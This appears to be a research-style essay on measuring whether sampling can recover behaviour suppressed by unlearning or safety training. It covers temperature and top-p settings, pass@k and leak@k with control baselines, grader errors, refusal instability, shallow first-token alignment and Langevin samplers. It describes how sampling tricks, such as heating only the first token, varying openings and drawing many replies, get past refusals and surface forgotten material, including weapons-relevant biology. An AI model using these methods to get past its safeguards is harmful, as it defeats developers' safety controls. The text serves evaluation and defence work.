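A suppressed answer usually has more than one token. Suppose it needs another twenty, and that at each of them one correct token competes with 50,000 irrelevant ones whose logits are again 15 lower. At a temperature of 1.5, the chance of getting through all twenty without an irrelevant token is about 1 in 20 billion. At a temperature of 1 it is 74%. For the complete answer, this gives:

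| Temperature for the first token | Temperature for the next twenty | Chance of the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 in 50 trillion |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 in 3,500 |

If the tester must use one temperature for every token, the best choice is about 1.05, which is hardly better than 1. Raising the temperature for only the first token makes the answer almost nine times as likely. This fits the leak that Reisizadeh and colleagues traced, where the first token was the obstacle and the rest followed easily once it was sampled.

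The damage depends on how far the irrelevant tokens' logits are below the correct token's. If the gap were 20 instead of 15, about one in five twenty-token answers would still contain no irrelevant tokens at a temperature of 1.5. Real models also differ in how much higher temperatures harm them. La Rosa tested thirteen open models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option exam questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, accuracy fell by 17 to 38 percentage points in six models and by at most 10 in the other seven. In the six, more outputs ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, but wrong answers did not increase. In the sample that La Rosa had another model classify, all of Llama 3.1's overlong outputs at 1.3 were degenerate text.

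Fine-tuning can change how easily a model breaks down as temperature rises. Hermes-3, which started from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B but had different further training, lost 19 points, while Llama lost 38. A fine-tuned model and its control may therefore break down at different temperatures, and if only one still writes sentences at a given temperature, it will score more hits for that reason alone.

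Errors also compound, because a model continues from the text it has just produced. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, found that the entropy of a model's predictions rises slowly with temperature at first and then sharply. To test whether flattening the probabilities was enough to cause the sharp rise, they made the model follow the greedily decoded text and computed the entropy at the same high temperatures. It stayed low, so the rise came mostly from the model continuing from bad text it had already sampled. The worked example ignores this effect, so it probably understates the harm.

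Several experiments support adding randomness at only a few tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics. The model was practically certain of about half of them (entropy below 0.01). They then varied the temperature separately for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and for the other 80%. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "however" or "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction. Raising the temperature for these tokens gave much better results than raising it for the rest, where it could lead to nonsense.

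This recipe may not work for suppressed behaviour, because fine-tuning can give refusal a very high probability. In the worked example, the first token matters most, but its entropy is only about 0.24 at a temperature of 1. Wang and colleagues' rule would not raise the temperature there, because the entropy is below their threshold of 0.672.

Varying the opening avoids this problem when the suppression acts at the start of the answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) compared varied openings with sampling the whole answer at temperatures of 1.3 and 1.6, in two small fine-tuned models. For the same number of draws, the models generally solved more problems with varied openings, especially with 8 to 32 draws. At 64 draws, the higher temperatures sometimes worked as well.

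### How top-p hides the token

At a temperature of 1, the most likely token in the example has a probability of 98.5%. Top-p sampling at 0.95 therefore keeps only that token and excludes the suppressed one, just as it excluded token C in the three-token vocabulary.

Whether a higher temperature can bring back the suppressed token depends on whether the software applies it before or after top-p filtering. If top-p filtering comes first, as it does by default in the widely used program llama.cpp, only the most likely token remains and the temperature has no effect. If the software applies a temperature of 1.5 first, the most likely token's probability falls to 30.6%, and the top-p set then includes the suppressed token and about 46,000 irrelevant ones.

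Choosing the set of candidate tokens before applying the temperature works better for ordinary writing. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested both orders on long-text tasks with two Qwen models. At a temperature of 1.5, top-p sampling at 0.95 scored 1% when the temperature came first and 25% when the software chose the set at a temperature of 1. But with the set chosen first, a tester looking for suppressed behaviour could raise the temperature to its maximum and get fluent text every time, while the suppressed token was never in the set.

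Top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, works well in this example because the suppressed token ranks second and so stays in the set at every temperature. With the top 40 tokens and a temperature of 3, its probability is 2.8%, about 600 times higher than in plain sampling at a temperature of 1. If fine-tuning had pushed it down to rank 41, top-k would remove it too. A tester who can read the logits should check the token's rank before choosing a setting.

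### Hits that anyone could get

A random guess at a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so the probability that at least one of 16 independent guesses is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 99%. Suppose a model always picks the same wrong option under greedy decoding. At a high enough temperature, its probability of picking each option approaches 25%, so 16 draws will almost certainly include the right answer, whether or not the model ever learned it.

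*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem in a set of probability problems at least once after 8,192 draws. The answers took only 30 different values, so someone picking uniformly from those values would have a 99% chance of solving any given problem within 136 draws. The paper proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a fixed share of the answers is correct. That works for an exam, which is meant to test reliability, but it would miss real recoveries of suppressed behaviour. A model that recites a customer's ten-digit phone number once in 1,000 draws would fail such a threshold, even though blind guessing would produce the number only about once in ten billion draws.

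The guessing baseline avoids both mistakes because it depends on the question. It is tiny for the phone number and 25% per draw for the four-option question, or higher if a model without the knowledge can rule out an obviously wrong option. The comparison also needs a suitable number of draws, k. If p is 1% and the baseline b is 0.01%, 500 draws produce a hit in 99.3% of tests of the fine-tuned model and 4.9% of tests of the control. With 100,000 draws, both figures are practically 100%.

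### What the person choosing adds

Counting a hit anywhere among k draws as a success assumes that a person or program recognises it. Selecting that hit adds information. An output can be selected only if it appears among the draws, and the chance of that is at most k times its probability in one draw. Selection can therefore make an output at most k times as likely, a gain of at most log₂(k) bits, since each bit is a doubling. The limit is 6 bits with 64 draws and 10 bits with 1,024.

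The average shift is smaller. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) studied the common method of drawing n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. They proved that the KL divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n nats. Earlier papers had treated this formula as the exact value. For 64 draws, this bound is about 4.6 bits.

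A million random guesses will probably include a given six-digit PIN, but only someone who already knows the PIN, or can try it on the lock, can tell which guess is right. The same is true of samples from a language model that has forgotten the PIN. A tester with an answer key can measure how often the right answer appears, but an attacker without one gains much less. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produced a correct answer to 98% of the MATH problems, but choosing its most common answer to each problem solved only about 43%.

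Automatic graders add false hits. Suppose a grader accepts every real instance of a behaviour and 1% of everything else. If the behaviour appears in 1% of draws, about half of the accepted outputs are real. If it appears in 0.01%, only about one in a hundred is. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this effect in answers to mathematics problems. When people rechecked the accepted answers, those that had taken more attempts to get were wrong more often. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same trend in programming and explains that the easy tasks succeed early, leaving the hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. Adding graders may not help much, since Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models used as judges.

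Both the chooser's information and the grader's mistakes can produce hits in a model that never had the behaviour. The control therefore needs the same prompts, temperature, cutoffs, number of draws and grader as the fine-tuned model. If b now includes the control's false hits and p those of the fine-tuned model, the amount recovered is

average over prompts of [(1 − b)ᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ]

Only the amount by which the fine-tuned model's success rate exceeds the control's at the same k counts as recovery. A positive difference still needs a check that the grader is not more lenient with one model's mistakes than with the other's.

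## Repeated sampling of language models trained to forget or refuse

Researchers have tested whether repeated sampling can recover facts that developers tried to make a language model forget, and answers to requests that it normally refuses. With forgotten facts, the main difficulty is telling whether the model remembered a correct answer or guessed it, so some benchmarks include a control model retrained without those facts. With refusals, the results depend heavily on the judge that decides whether a reply counts as a refusal.

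### What greedy decoding missed

Early tests of unlearning usually checked one greedy answer per question. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sampled 1,024 answers per question. One model they tested was a version of Llama 2 that had already been trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that the training had worked. From the sampled answers, the researchers calculated an upper limit on the chance that the next answer would contain the forgotten keyword. This limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions, which requires the keyword to appear in about 80 of the 1,024 answers. A model that had never read the books would be unlikely to produce an unusual name such as Hermione that often, but it could produce an everyday word that often. The experiment did not include such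 a model as a control.

The paper also used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. On one question, pairs of unlearning methods had identical greedy scores but very different spreads of sampled scores. For gradient ascent and for GradDiff, which adds training on facts to keep, greedy decoding matched the average sampled score but missed the answers that revealed the most.

Their score, ROUGE-L, measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, which is a crude test of knowledge. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, the answer that an author "predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy" scored 0.8 out of 1, although the correct genre was historical fiction.

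Scholten and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave harmful requests to three small chat and base models. For the request they examined in detail, the sampled replies were on average more toxic than the greedy reply in every model. They used top-p sampling at 0.9 throughout, so they may have missed rarer replies.

### Counting the worst of k answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues wanted to know how much a model reveals to someone who keeps asking. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers:

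leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

Each S is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the forgotten information an answer contains. If the score can only be 0 or 1, leak@k is the same as pass@k, with leaks in place of solved problems.

To estimate it, they drew n = 200 answers per question and counted the number c that leaked. The estimate for one question is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no leak. If 2 of the 200 answers leak, for example, 54% of all sets of 64 contain at least one leak. Drawing a single set of 64 would also give the right result on average, but for any one question it could only return 0 or 1. For scores between 0 and 1, they apply the formula at every possible threshold and average the results.

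The formula also magnifies scoring errors. One wrong answer marked correct among 200 gives a question a leak@128 of 64%. If a scorer accepted 0.5% of all wrong answers, a model that never answered correctly would still score about 47% at 128 draws.

The experiments covered three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Material to forget | Model | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 400 facts about 20 of the invented authors | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | A language model checks whether the answer implies the correct one |
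| MUSE-News | BBC news articles, with 100 questions | Llama 2, 7 billion | Share of the correct answer's words that appear in order |
| WMDP | Biology knowledge that could help to make weapons | Zephyr, 7 billion | Multiple choice, and a language model as judge of free text |

The researchers combined temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 with top-p values from the same list. On TOFU, as they drew more answers, leakage stayed nearly constant at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.2, but grew at a temperature of 0.2 with no top-p cutoff. They concluded that top-p is the main cause of leakage and that temperature mostly amplifies it.

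This pattern can arise from the arithmetic of the two settings alone. Suppose the most likely first token has a probability of two thirds and the sensitive one has a third. A top-p of 0.2 keeps only the most likely token, so sampling becomes greedy decoding. Without a cutoff, a temperature of 0.2 changes the odds from 2 to 1 into 32 to 1, so the sensitive token still appears about once in 33 draws, and 128 draws almost certainly include it. A top-p of 0.2 therefore restricts sampling much more than a temperature of 0.2 does. The result is a good reason to switch off the cutoff before testing, but it doesn't show that top-p matters more than temperature in general.

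### One token and the rest of the answer

Besides the leak that began with "13 years", Reisizadeh and colleagues traced one in which an unlearned model output the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. In the two leaking answers they analysed, the model gave the digit 4 a probability of 18% after the pound sign and the final 0 a probability of 86%.

This rise in confidence is weaker evidence of memory than it seems. Many prices end in 50, so a model that had never seen this price would also give 0 a high probability after "£45.5". In the other example, "years" may likewise be a natural word after "13". The informative tokens are the ones that a model would get wrong if it had never seen the article, and only the control's probabilities for the same tokens can identify them.

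The training formula gives a better reason to expect that later tokens survive. A popular unlearning method called negative preference optimisation, or NPO, minimises

(2/β) log(1 + (π(y)/π₀(y))^β)

where π(y) is the current probability of an unwanted answer, π₀(y) is its probability before unlearning, and β is a setting unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Gradient ascent never stops pushing an answer down, but NPO's push fades as the answer becomes rare. With β at 0.5, the value that Reisizadeh and colleagues used on TOFU, it falls to 2% of its initial strength once the answer is 10,000 times less likely than before. Training can get there by making only the first token 10,000 times less likely. If sampling then happens to pick that token, the rest of the answer may be as probable as it ever was.

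### The retrained control leaks too

The TOFU results at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff include a control model that was never trained on the 20 authors. The last column gives the average score on questions about authors the models were supposed to remember.

| Model | Leak, 1 draw | Leak, 16 draws | Leak, 128 draws | Authors to remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% | 36.9% |
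| GradDiff | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 36.4% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Retrained control | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% | 38.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% | 37.7% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% | 35.0% |
| PMC | 1.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 39.7% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods create only an "illusion" of forgetting. But the same measure would also count the control as failing to forget, even though it never learned the facts. The questions are about invented authors, so the control can't have read about them elsewhere. Its 62.2% must come from lucky guesses and from wrong answers that the scorer accepted. Some answers are easy to guess. For example, one question asks how an author identifies in terms of gender, and the expected answer is that she is part of the LGBTQ+ community.

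Subtracting the control shrinks the effect but doesn't eliminate it. At 128 draws, the original model is 26.4 percentage points above the control and the NPO model is 12.3 points above it, so nearly half of the original's lead remained after unlearning, compared with less than a third at one draw. When the researchers repeated one evaluation 25 times with new random seeds, the 128-draw score had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, so luck in the draws can't explain a 12-point gap. A second training run might still give a different gap.

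On average, NPO leaked 19.0% of the answers under greedy decoding and 20.5% under sampling. Reisizadeh and colleagues explain that these averages are close because two opposite changes nearly cancel out. Questions that leaked under greedy decoding leaked in only 62.4% of samples, while questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding did so in 10.7%.

The control's average doubled, from 8.3% with greedy decoding to 16.8% with sampling. Even if every sample repeated its correct greedy answers, the control must have answered the remaining questions correctly in at least 9.3% of samples. If it repeated its correct greedy answers only as often as NPO did, that rate is 12.7%. In a single sample, NPO's new leaks were therefore about as frequent as the control's correct guesses.

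The difference appears with more draws. Assuming that every question a model answers correctly with greedy decoding is also answered correctly at least once in 128 draws, the NPO model leaked answers to about 69% of the questions that had looked safe, and the control about 59%. A likely explanation is that the control's lucky guesses are mostly on easy questions, while the NPO model's leftover knowledge gives it a small chance of answering many harder ones, which repeated sampling is well suited to detect.

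LoUK, another unlearning method, shows why a comparison needs several values of k. It scored far below the control at one draw but was almost level with it at 128. Between 64 and 128 draws, its score rose by 12 points and the control's by 6, so LoUK would probably overtake the control at 256. A tester who stopped at 16 draws would not have seen LoUK nearly catch up.

BLUR-NPO, PMC and RULE all leak less than the control. A very low score can itself reveal information, though Reisizadeh and colleagues treat a score near zero as the goal. Suppose an author could write in any of ten genres. A model trained on nothing about the author would occasionally name each of them. If an unlearned model names nine and never the tenth, the tenth is probably the answer. This inference depends on what the model writes instead, because a model that declines every question about the author reveals only that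 someone wanted the author forgotten. A company that must never print a customer's phone number may still prefer the low score, but under the stricter definition of unlearning that score counts against the method.

Results on the other two benchmarks need the same caution. On MUSE-News, the original model scored 97% at 128 draws, NPO 94% and BLUR-NPO 79%. In the examples, the control also gave correct answers within 128 draws, producing both the 100 gigabytes that hackers stole from a Russian weapons maker and the 11,000 job cuts at Vodafone. It may have guessed these round numbers by luck, or other articles in its training data may have mentioned them. The scoring also gives partial credit, so "5 gigabytes" would earn half a point on the question about the stolen data.

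WMDP has no retrained model to serve as a control. Its multiple-choice score rose with the number of samples, k, for RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representations of the unwanted topic, but repeated guessing among four options would have the same effect. In free text, RMU leaked clearly at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff, and hardly at all with the temperature and cutoff both at 0.2. The judge gave a middle score to any relevant fact, so ordinary knowledge of biology could have earned some of these points. NPO's score stayed at 26% at every setting. When the researchers added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", NPO chose it 94.2% of the time, and its free-text answers were often gibberish.

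All of these tests repeat a fixed list of questions. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes forgetting under a fixed test from the stronger goal of ensuring that the information can't be recovered in other ways, such as by asking the same question in another language. Sampling more answers to each question makes a fixed test more sensitive, but it doesn't show whether the information can be recovered in those other ways.

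### Training against sampled leaks

Scholten and colleagues tried to close the gap between greedy decoding and sampling by adding an entropy penalty to NPO. The penalty trains the model to concentrate its probability on few tokens when it answers questions about the forgotten material. An optional second term encourages variety on everything else. They also set the temperature to 0 whenever the average probability of the model's top tokens was above 0.9.

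With the entropy penalty, sampled answers on forgotten topics became much more uniform and leaked less. Without the second term, answers to unrelated questions also became less varied. At full strength, the penalty reduced a general usefulness score from 0.503 to 0.492 when the model had to forget 10% of the authors, and to 0.469 when it had to forget 5%.

For a tester, the greater problem is that the penalty makes sampling resemble greedy decoding. A model that always gives the same harmless answer will pass a test based on 1,024 samples, whatever its weights still contain. The method also did worse when Reisizadeh and colleagues tested it. NPO with the penalty leaked 76.4% at 128 draws, slightly more than plain NPO. But they trained it at a tenth of the original learning rate, and their description doesn't include the temperature rule, so this is not a clean replication.

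Their own method, RULE, trains on the leaks that sampling finds. It begins with an ordinary round of unlearning and then repeats three steps:

1. The model writes 20 answers to every question about the material to forget and 5 to every question about the material to keep.
2. The scorer picks out the answers that contain the correct information, and the program adds them to the two training sets.
3. The model trains for five more passes through the enlarged sets, unlearning one and keeping the other.

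Three repetitions on TOFU reduced leakage at 128 draws to 4.1%, taking about two hours compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning. The score on the other authors did not get worse. The three rounds draw only 60 answers per question, so a leak with a probability of 1% would more likely than not never appear. Suppressing the leaks that were sampled must also have reduced many that never appeared.

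The TOFU result favours RULE in one respect, because RULE trained the model on the test questions themselves and used the same scorer to find leaks. The model therefore also learned to avoid wrong answers that the scorer mistakenly accepts as correct. For MUSE-News, another model wrote separate training questions, which were checked to ensure that none overlapped with the test. Starting from BLUR-NPO, RULE reduced leakage at 128 draws only from 79% to 68%, while the score on material to keep fell from 24% to 20%. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that RULE partly teaches the model to avoid particular answers to particular questions.

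### Refusals that change from draw to draw

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. A language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On average, 7.8% of the requests received different labels across seeds at a temperature of 0, and 19.4% did at a temperature of 1.

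Flips can occur at a temperature of 0 even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. Graphics processors can round numbers differently from run to run, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Llama 3.1 8B wrote five identical replies to 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) also reports that the success rates of AI agents varied between runs at a temperature of 0. Some of Larsen's flips came from the judge, which gave mixed labels to Qwen's replies for 9 of the 154 requests where all five replies were identical.

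Many flips also fell short of a full answer. Across all 20 replies per request, 24.9% of the requests flipped, but only 11.4% did if partial compliance counted as refusal. Full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1, at 3.0% of replies, perhaps because some replies at that temperature were less coherent. Higher temperature made the models less predictable without making full answers more common on average. Someone who can try repeatedly still benefits from the unpredictability, because at least one of the 20 replies complied fully for 13% of the combinations of request and model.

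The instability was concentrated in certain topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Larsen suspects that the boundaries are less clear for copyright. If so, sampling revealed the lack of a settled policy on refusals more than a hidden ability.

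Larsen also estimated how often a single reply differs from the majority. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened for about 7.5% of requests when the majority was taken over all 20 replies. When it was taken over the five seeds at a fixed temperature, the figure was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. These figures understate how often a single reply would miss suppressed behaviour. If a model refuses 19 times and complies once, the majority label is "refusal", so a tester who sees only a refusal is counted as having judged the request correctly.

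### Larger and newer models

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and drew ten replies to each. The table gives the share of these prompts for which at least one reply was coherent and not a refusal:

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
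| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.2% | 25.1% |

Size alone doesn't predict how many refusals a model loses. The largest Gemma model kept its refusals better than the smaller Gemma models, but the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model lost more than the 9-billion-parameter one. The prompts included harmless requests that the models had refused needlessly, and replies that a task was impossible counted as non-refusals. The share of harmful answers must therefore be lower than the share of lost refusals shown in the table.

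Removing incoherent replies made a large difference. At a temperature of 2 and Llama's default top-p of 0.9, an automatic detector flagged 99.97% of Llama's replies as degenerate text. Howard and colleagues had to use a stricter cutoff to get readable replies from Llama.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B and two smaller models. With three replies per prompt at a temperature of 0, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failures. Failures included incoherent replies as well as harmful ones. With up to 100 replies per prompt, many prompts that had looked safe occasionally led to failures. Models with similar scores on the three-reply test differed by up to a factor of two in how often they failed.

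Broadwater also reports that the estimated failure rate rose with the number of samples and settled after 20 to 50. But for independent draws, the expected rate is the same whether a tester takes 3 samples or 100. More samples make the estimate more precise and raise the share of prompts with at least one failure. That share is the relevant measure when a single failure does harm.

### Why the opening of a refusal matters

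Refusals are sensitive to sampling partly because safety training mainly affects how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the token-by-token predictions of base models and their safety-trained versions on harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

Even a model without safety training tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the test requests. Starting its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share to 2.1%. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making such openings likely, even if a harmful continuation stays probable after a different opening. Reinforcement learning may then leave that probability unchanged, because the model rarely writes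 the harmful continuation and so training rarely penalises it.

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time and otherwise always answers the request. The chance of getting an answer is then 2% with one sample, and the chance of getting at least one is 18% with ten. If the model went back to refusing in nine out of ten responses that didn't open with a refusal, these chances would fall to 0.2% and 2%.

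Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 256 examples of replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. After this training, the share of requests that got harmful replies when the sampling settings were varied fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on one set of requests and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another.

The newer experiments by Howard and colleagues support part of this account. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 7B refused 91 harmful requests in one benchmark, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". Sampling at a temperature of 2 made 43% of the replies to refused prompts depart from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of these were still refusals, worded differently.

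Whether the model will refuse also seems to be determined before it writes anything. In all seven models, a simple classifier could use the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict, with very few errors, whether the greedy reply would be a refusal. Random sampling can still change the outcome, because the model continues from whichever token was sampled, including one that begins an answer.

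## When Langevin and tempered samplers reach a rare mode

A language model that writes one token at a time draws each answer independently, so a behaviour with probability p appears in a fraction p of its answers. Some samplers for images and other continuous data instead start at some point and move through the space of possible outputs in small random steps. How often they reach a rare behaviour can depend mostly on where they start and what lies between that point and the behaviour, and hardly at all on p.

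### The Langevin update

The standard example is Langevin dynamics. It needs only the score, which here means the gradient of the log-probability density, ∇ log p(x). The score points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, describe the method. With h for the step size, each step is

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + (h/2) ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁) + √h · zₜ

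Here xₜ₋₁ is the current output, for example the brightness values of the pixels in a picture. The middle term moves it towards more probable outputs. The last term adds fresh Gaussian noise zₜ with variance 1, which keeps the chain from settling at the nearest peak in probability. If the steps are tiny and there is no limit on their number, the two terms balance so that the chain visits each region in proportion to its probability under p. After a realistic number of steps, the proportions can still be far off.

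Suppose a model's outputs are single numbers from two bell curves with variance 1. The curve around −5 has 99.9% of the probability and stands for the behaviour that fine-tuning taught. The curve around +5 has 0.1% and stands for the suppressed behaviour. The score is then

∇ log p(x) = −(x + 5) · (1 − r(x)) − (x − 5) · r(x)

where r(x) is the probability that an output at x came from the rare curve. Near +5, r(x) is practically 1, so the score is −(x − 5), the same as if the other curve did not exist. The weight of 0.1% has dropped out. It is a constant factor of the density in that region, the logarithm turns it into a constant term, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

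The weight matters only in the narrow zone where both curves contribute noticeably. It sets the point where the score changes direction, which is 0.72 in this example and would be 0 if the weights were equal. If a tester starts many chains at points spread evenly between −10 and 10 and runs each one briefly, about 46% end in the rare mode, because that share starts above 0.72. If fine-tuning had reduced the weight to one in a million, the share would still be 43%. The peak at +5 would disappear only at a weight of about 5 in 10²⁰.

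As an estimate of the behaviour's probability, 46% is too high by a factor of more than 400. But this kind of sampling is very sensitive for detecting whether the rare mode exists. In a control model with only the curve around −5, all of those chains would end up there.

### Crossing the barrier

Chains that start in the common mode rarely find the other one. To get from −5 to +5, a chain has to pass through the improbable region around 0.72, and for most of the way the score pushes it back. The crossing time follows the Arrhenius law, originally a rule about the speed of chemical reactions. As Son (2026), in *Rapid Convergence of Langevin AIS for Multimodal Distributions on R^d*, explains, it is of the order of

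exp(barrier / temperature)

where the barrier is the drop in log-density from the peak to the lowest point of the easiest path. In the example the barrier is about 15.5, so a crossing takes on the order of e¹⁶, or several million, relaxation times. A relaxation time is roughly how long a chain needs to forget its starting point within one mode. At a step size of 0.02 it is about 100 steps, so the crossing takes several hundred million.

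Crossing back from the rare mode is faster because its peak is lower. The barrier from that side is only 8.6, so a crossing takes several thousand relaxation times. This difference in crossing times would give the two modes their correct weights of 99.9% and 0.1%, but only in a chain long enough to cross many times in both directions.

Raising the temperature greatly shortens the wait. At four times the temperature, the crossing from −5 takes about e⁴, or roughly 50, relaxation times. Ge, Lee and Risteski (2017) note in *Beyond Log-concavity* that, for plain Langevin dynamics, raising the temperature is equivalent to adding more noise. Multiplying the noise by √T, which is 2 here, gives a chain whose long-run distribution is proportional to p^(1/T). The rare mode's share of this flattened distribution is about 15%.

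A tester can exploit this by running chains hot until they have had time to cross, then cooling them abruptly, which traps each chain on the side where it happens to be. The same distribution therefore gives very different hit rates:

| Procedure | Share ending in the rare mode |
|---|---|
| Exact sampling | 0.1% |
| Short chains that start evenly between −10 and 10 | 46% |
| Chains that start at −5 and run for 100 relaxation times | about 0.001% |
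| Chains that start at −5, run at four times the temperature and cool abruptly | about 15% |

The starting point and the barrier can therefore matter far more than the weight fine-tuning gave the old behaviour. A tester who started every chain from an ordinary output of the fine-tuned model might not see the old behaviour at all, even if it were a hundred times more common than in this example.

### Why heavy noise brings the weights back

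Song and Ermon tested Langevin dynamics on a similar problem in two dimensions, with one bell curve around (−5, −5) holding 20% of the probability and another around (5, 5) holding 80%. Even with the exact score, the samples had the wrong proportions. Song and Ermon got the right proportions with annealing, which means running Langevin dynamics first on a heavily blurred version of the distribution and then on less and less blurred ones. The blurring used ten noise levels, from a standard deviation of 10 down to 0.1, and each stage started from the final points of the one before.

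In the one-dimensional example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 widens both curves so much that they merge into one hump, and the barrier disappears. The score also depends on the weights again. The point where the two curves contribute equally to the density moves from 0.69 to about 70, so the common curve now contributes almost all the density at +5, and a chain there drifts towards −5. As the noise decreases, the modes separate and the barrier grows, but by then only about 0.1% of the chains are on the rare side.

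Image diffusion models work on the same principle. Dividing the network's noise estimate by the noise level and reversing the sign gives an estimate of the score of the blurred distribution, and the sampler starts from pure noise and gradually reduces the noise level. With an accurate network, an ordinary diffusion sampler therefore produces a rare mode in proportion to its weight, even though that weight has almost no effect on short runs of plain Langevin dynamics. In the example, a tester would need 693 seeds for an even chance of seeing the rare mode.

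With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, the starting noise determines the output. In one dimension, an ideal sampler of this kind keeps the starting values in order, so the rare mode comes from the highest 0.1% of values, which are more than 3.1 standard deviations above the average. A tester who chose these values would get the rare mode every time. In an image model, the right starting points are much harder to find, and choosing them well requires knowing something about what the missing picture looks like.

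Annealing helps a sampler move between modes only if it starts with enough noise. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *On the Mode-Seeking Properties of Langevin Dynamics*, trained a network on handwritten digits, about half of them white on black and the rest black on white. When annealing started at a noise level of 1, the samples tended to keep the background colour of their starting image. When it started at 50, both background colours appeared.

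These results also depend on how accurate the learned score is. A network has little to learn from where training data are scarce, and in Song and Ermon's toy problem the score was reliable only close to the peaks. Fine-tuning may distort the score further around the pictures it was meant to suppress. The share of seeds that lead to a suppressed picture may therefore not match the weight the training formula predicts.

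### When a wide mode hides the narrow ones

Spreading the starting points works well in one dimension because chains that start on nearly half of the line reach the rare mode. It can fail completely in higher dimensions, even when the hidden modes are not rare. Cheng and colleagues built a mixture of three round Gaussians in 100 dimensions. One was wide, with variance 3, and held 20% of the probability. The other two were narrow, with variance 1, and held 40% each. Even with the exact score, chains that started in the wide mode found neither narrow mode in a million steps.

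A chain can miss a rare mode even without a high barrier in the way. At a typical point of the wide mode, each narrow mode contributes only about one part in 10⁴¹ of the density, so the score contains practically no information about where that narrow mode is. The chain has to find a small region within a huge volume by chance. Cheng and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of such mixtures, a chain starting in the wide mode will almost certainly miss all the narrow ones unless the number of steps grows exponentially with the dimension.

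An image model could have the same problem if a suppressed picture takes up a small region surrounded by many different faintly plausible images. Failing to find the picture with plain Langevin dynamics would then be very weak evidence that it is gone.

Cheng and colleagues found that it helps to sample in pieces. They divided the 100 numbers into patches of ten and ran Langevin dynamics on one patch at a time, conditional on the patches before it. The chains reached both narrow modes within 1,000 steps, and with more steps they also produced the right proportions. A language model similarly writes one token at a time. Langevin methods for text lose this advantage when they revise a whole passage at once.

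### Simulated tempering

Running a chain hot helps it to cross barriers but gives the wrong distribution. Simulated tempering corrects this by letting the chain change temperature as it goes:

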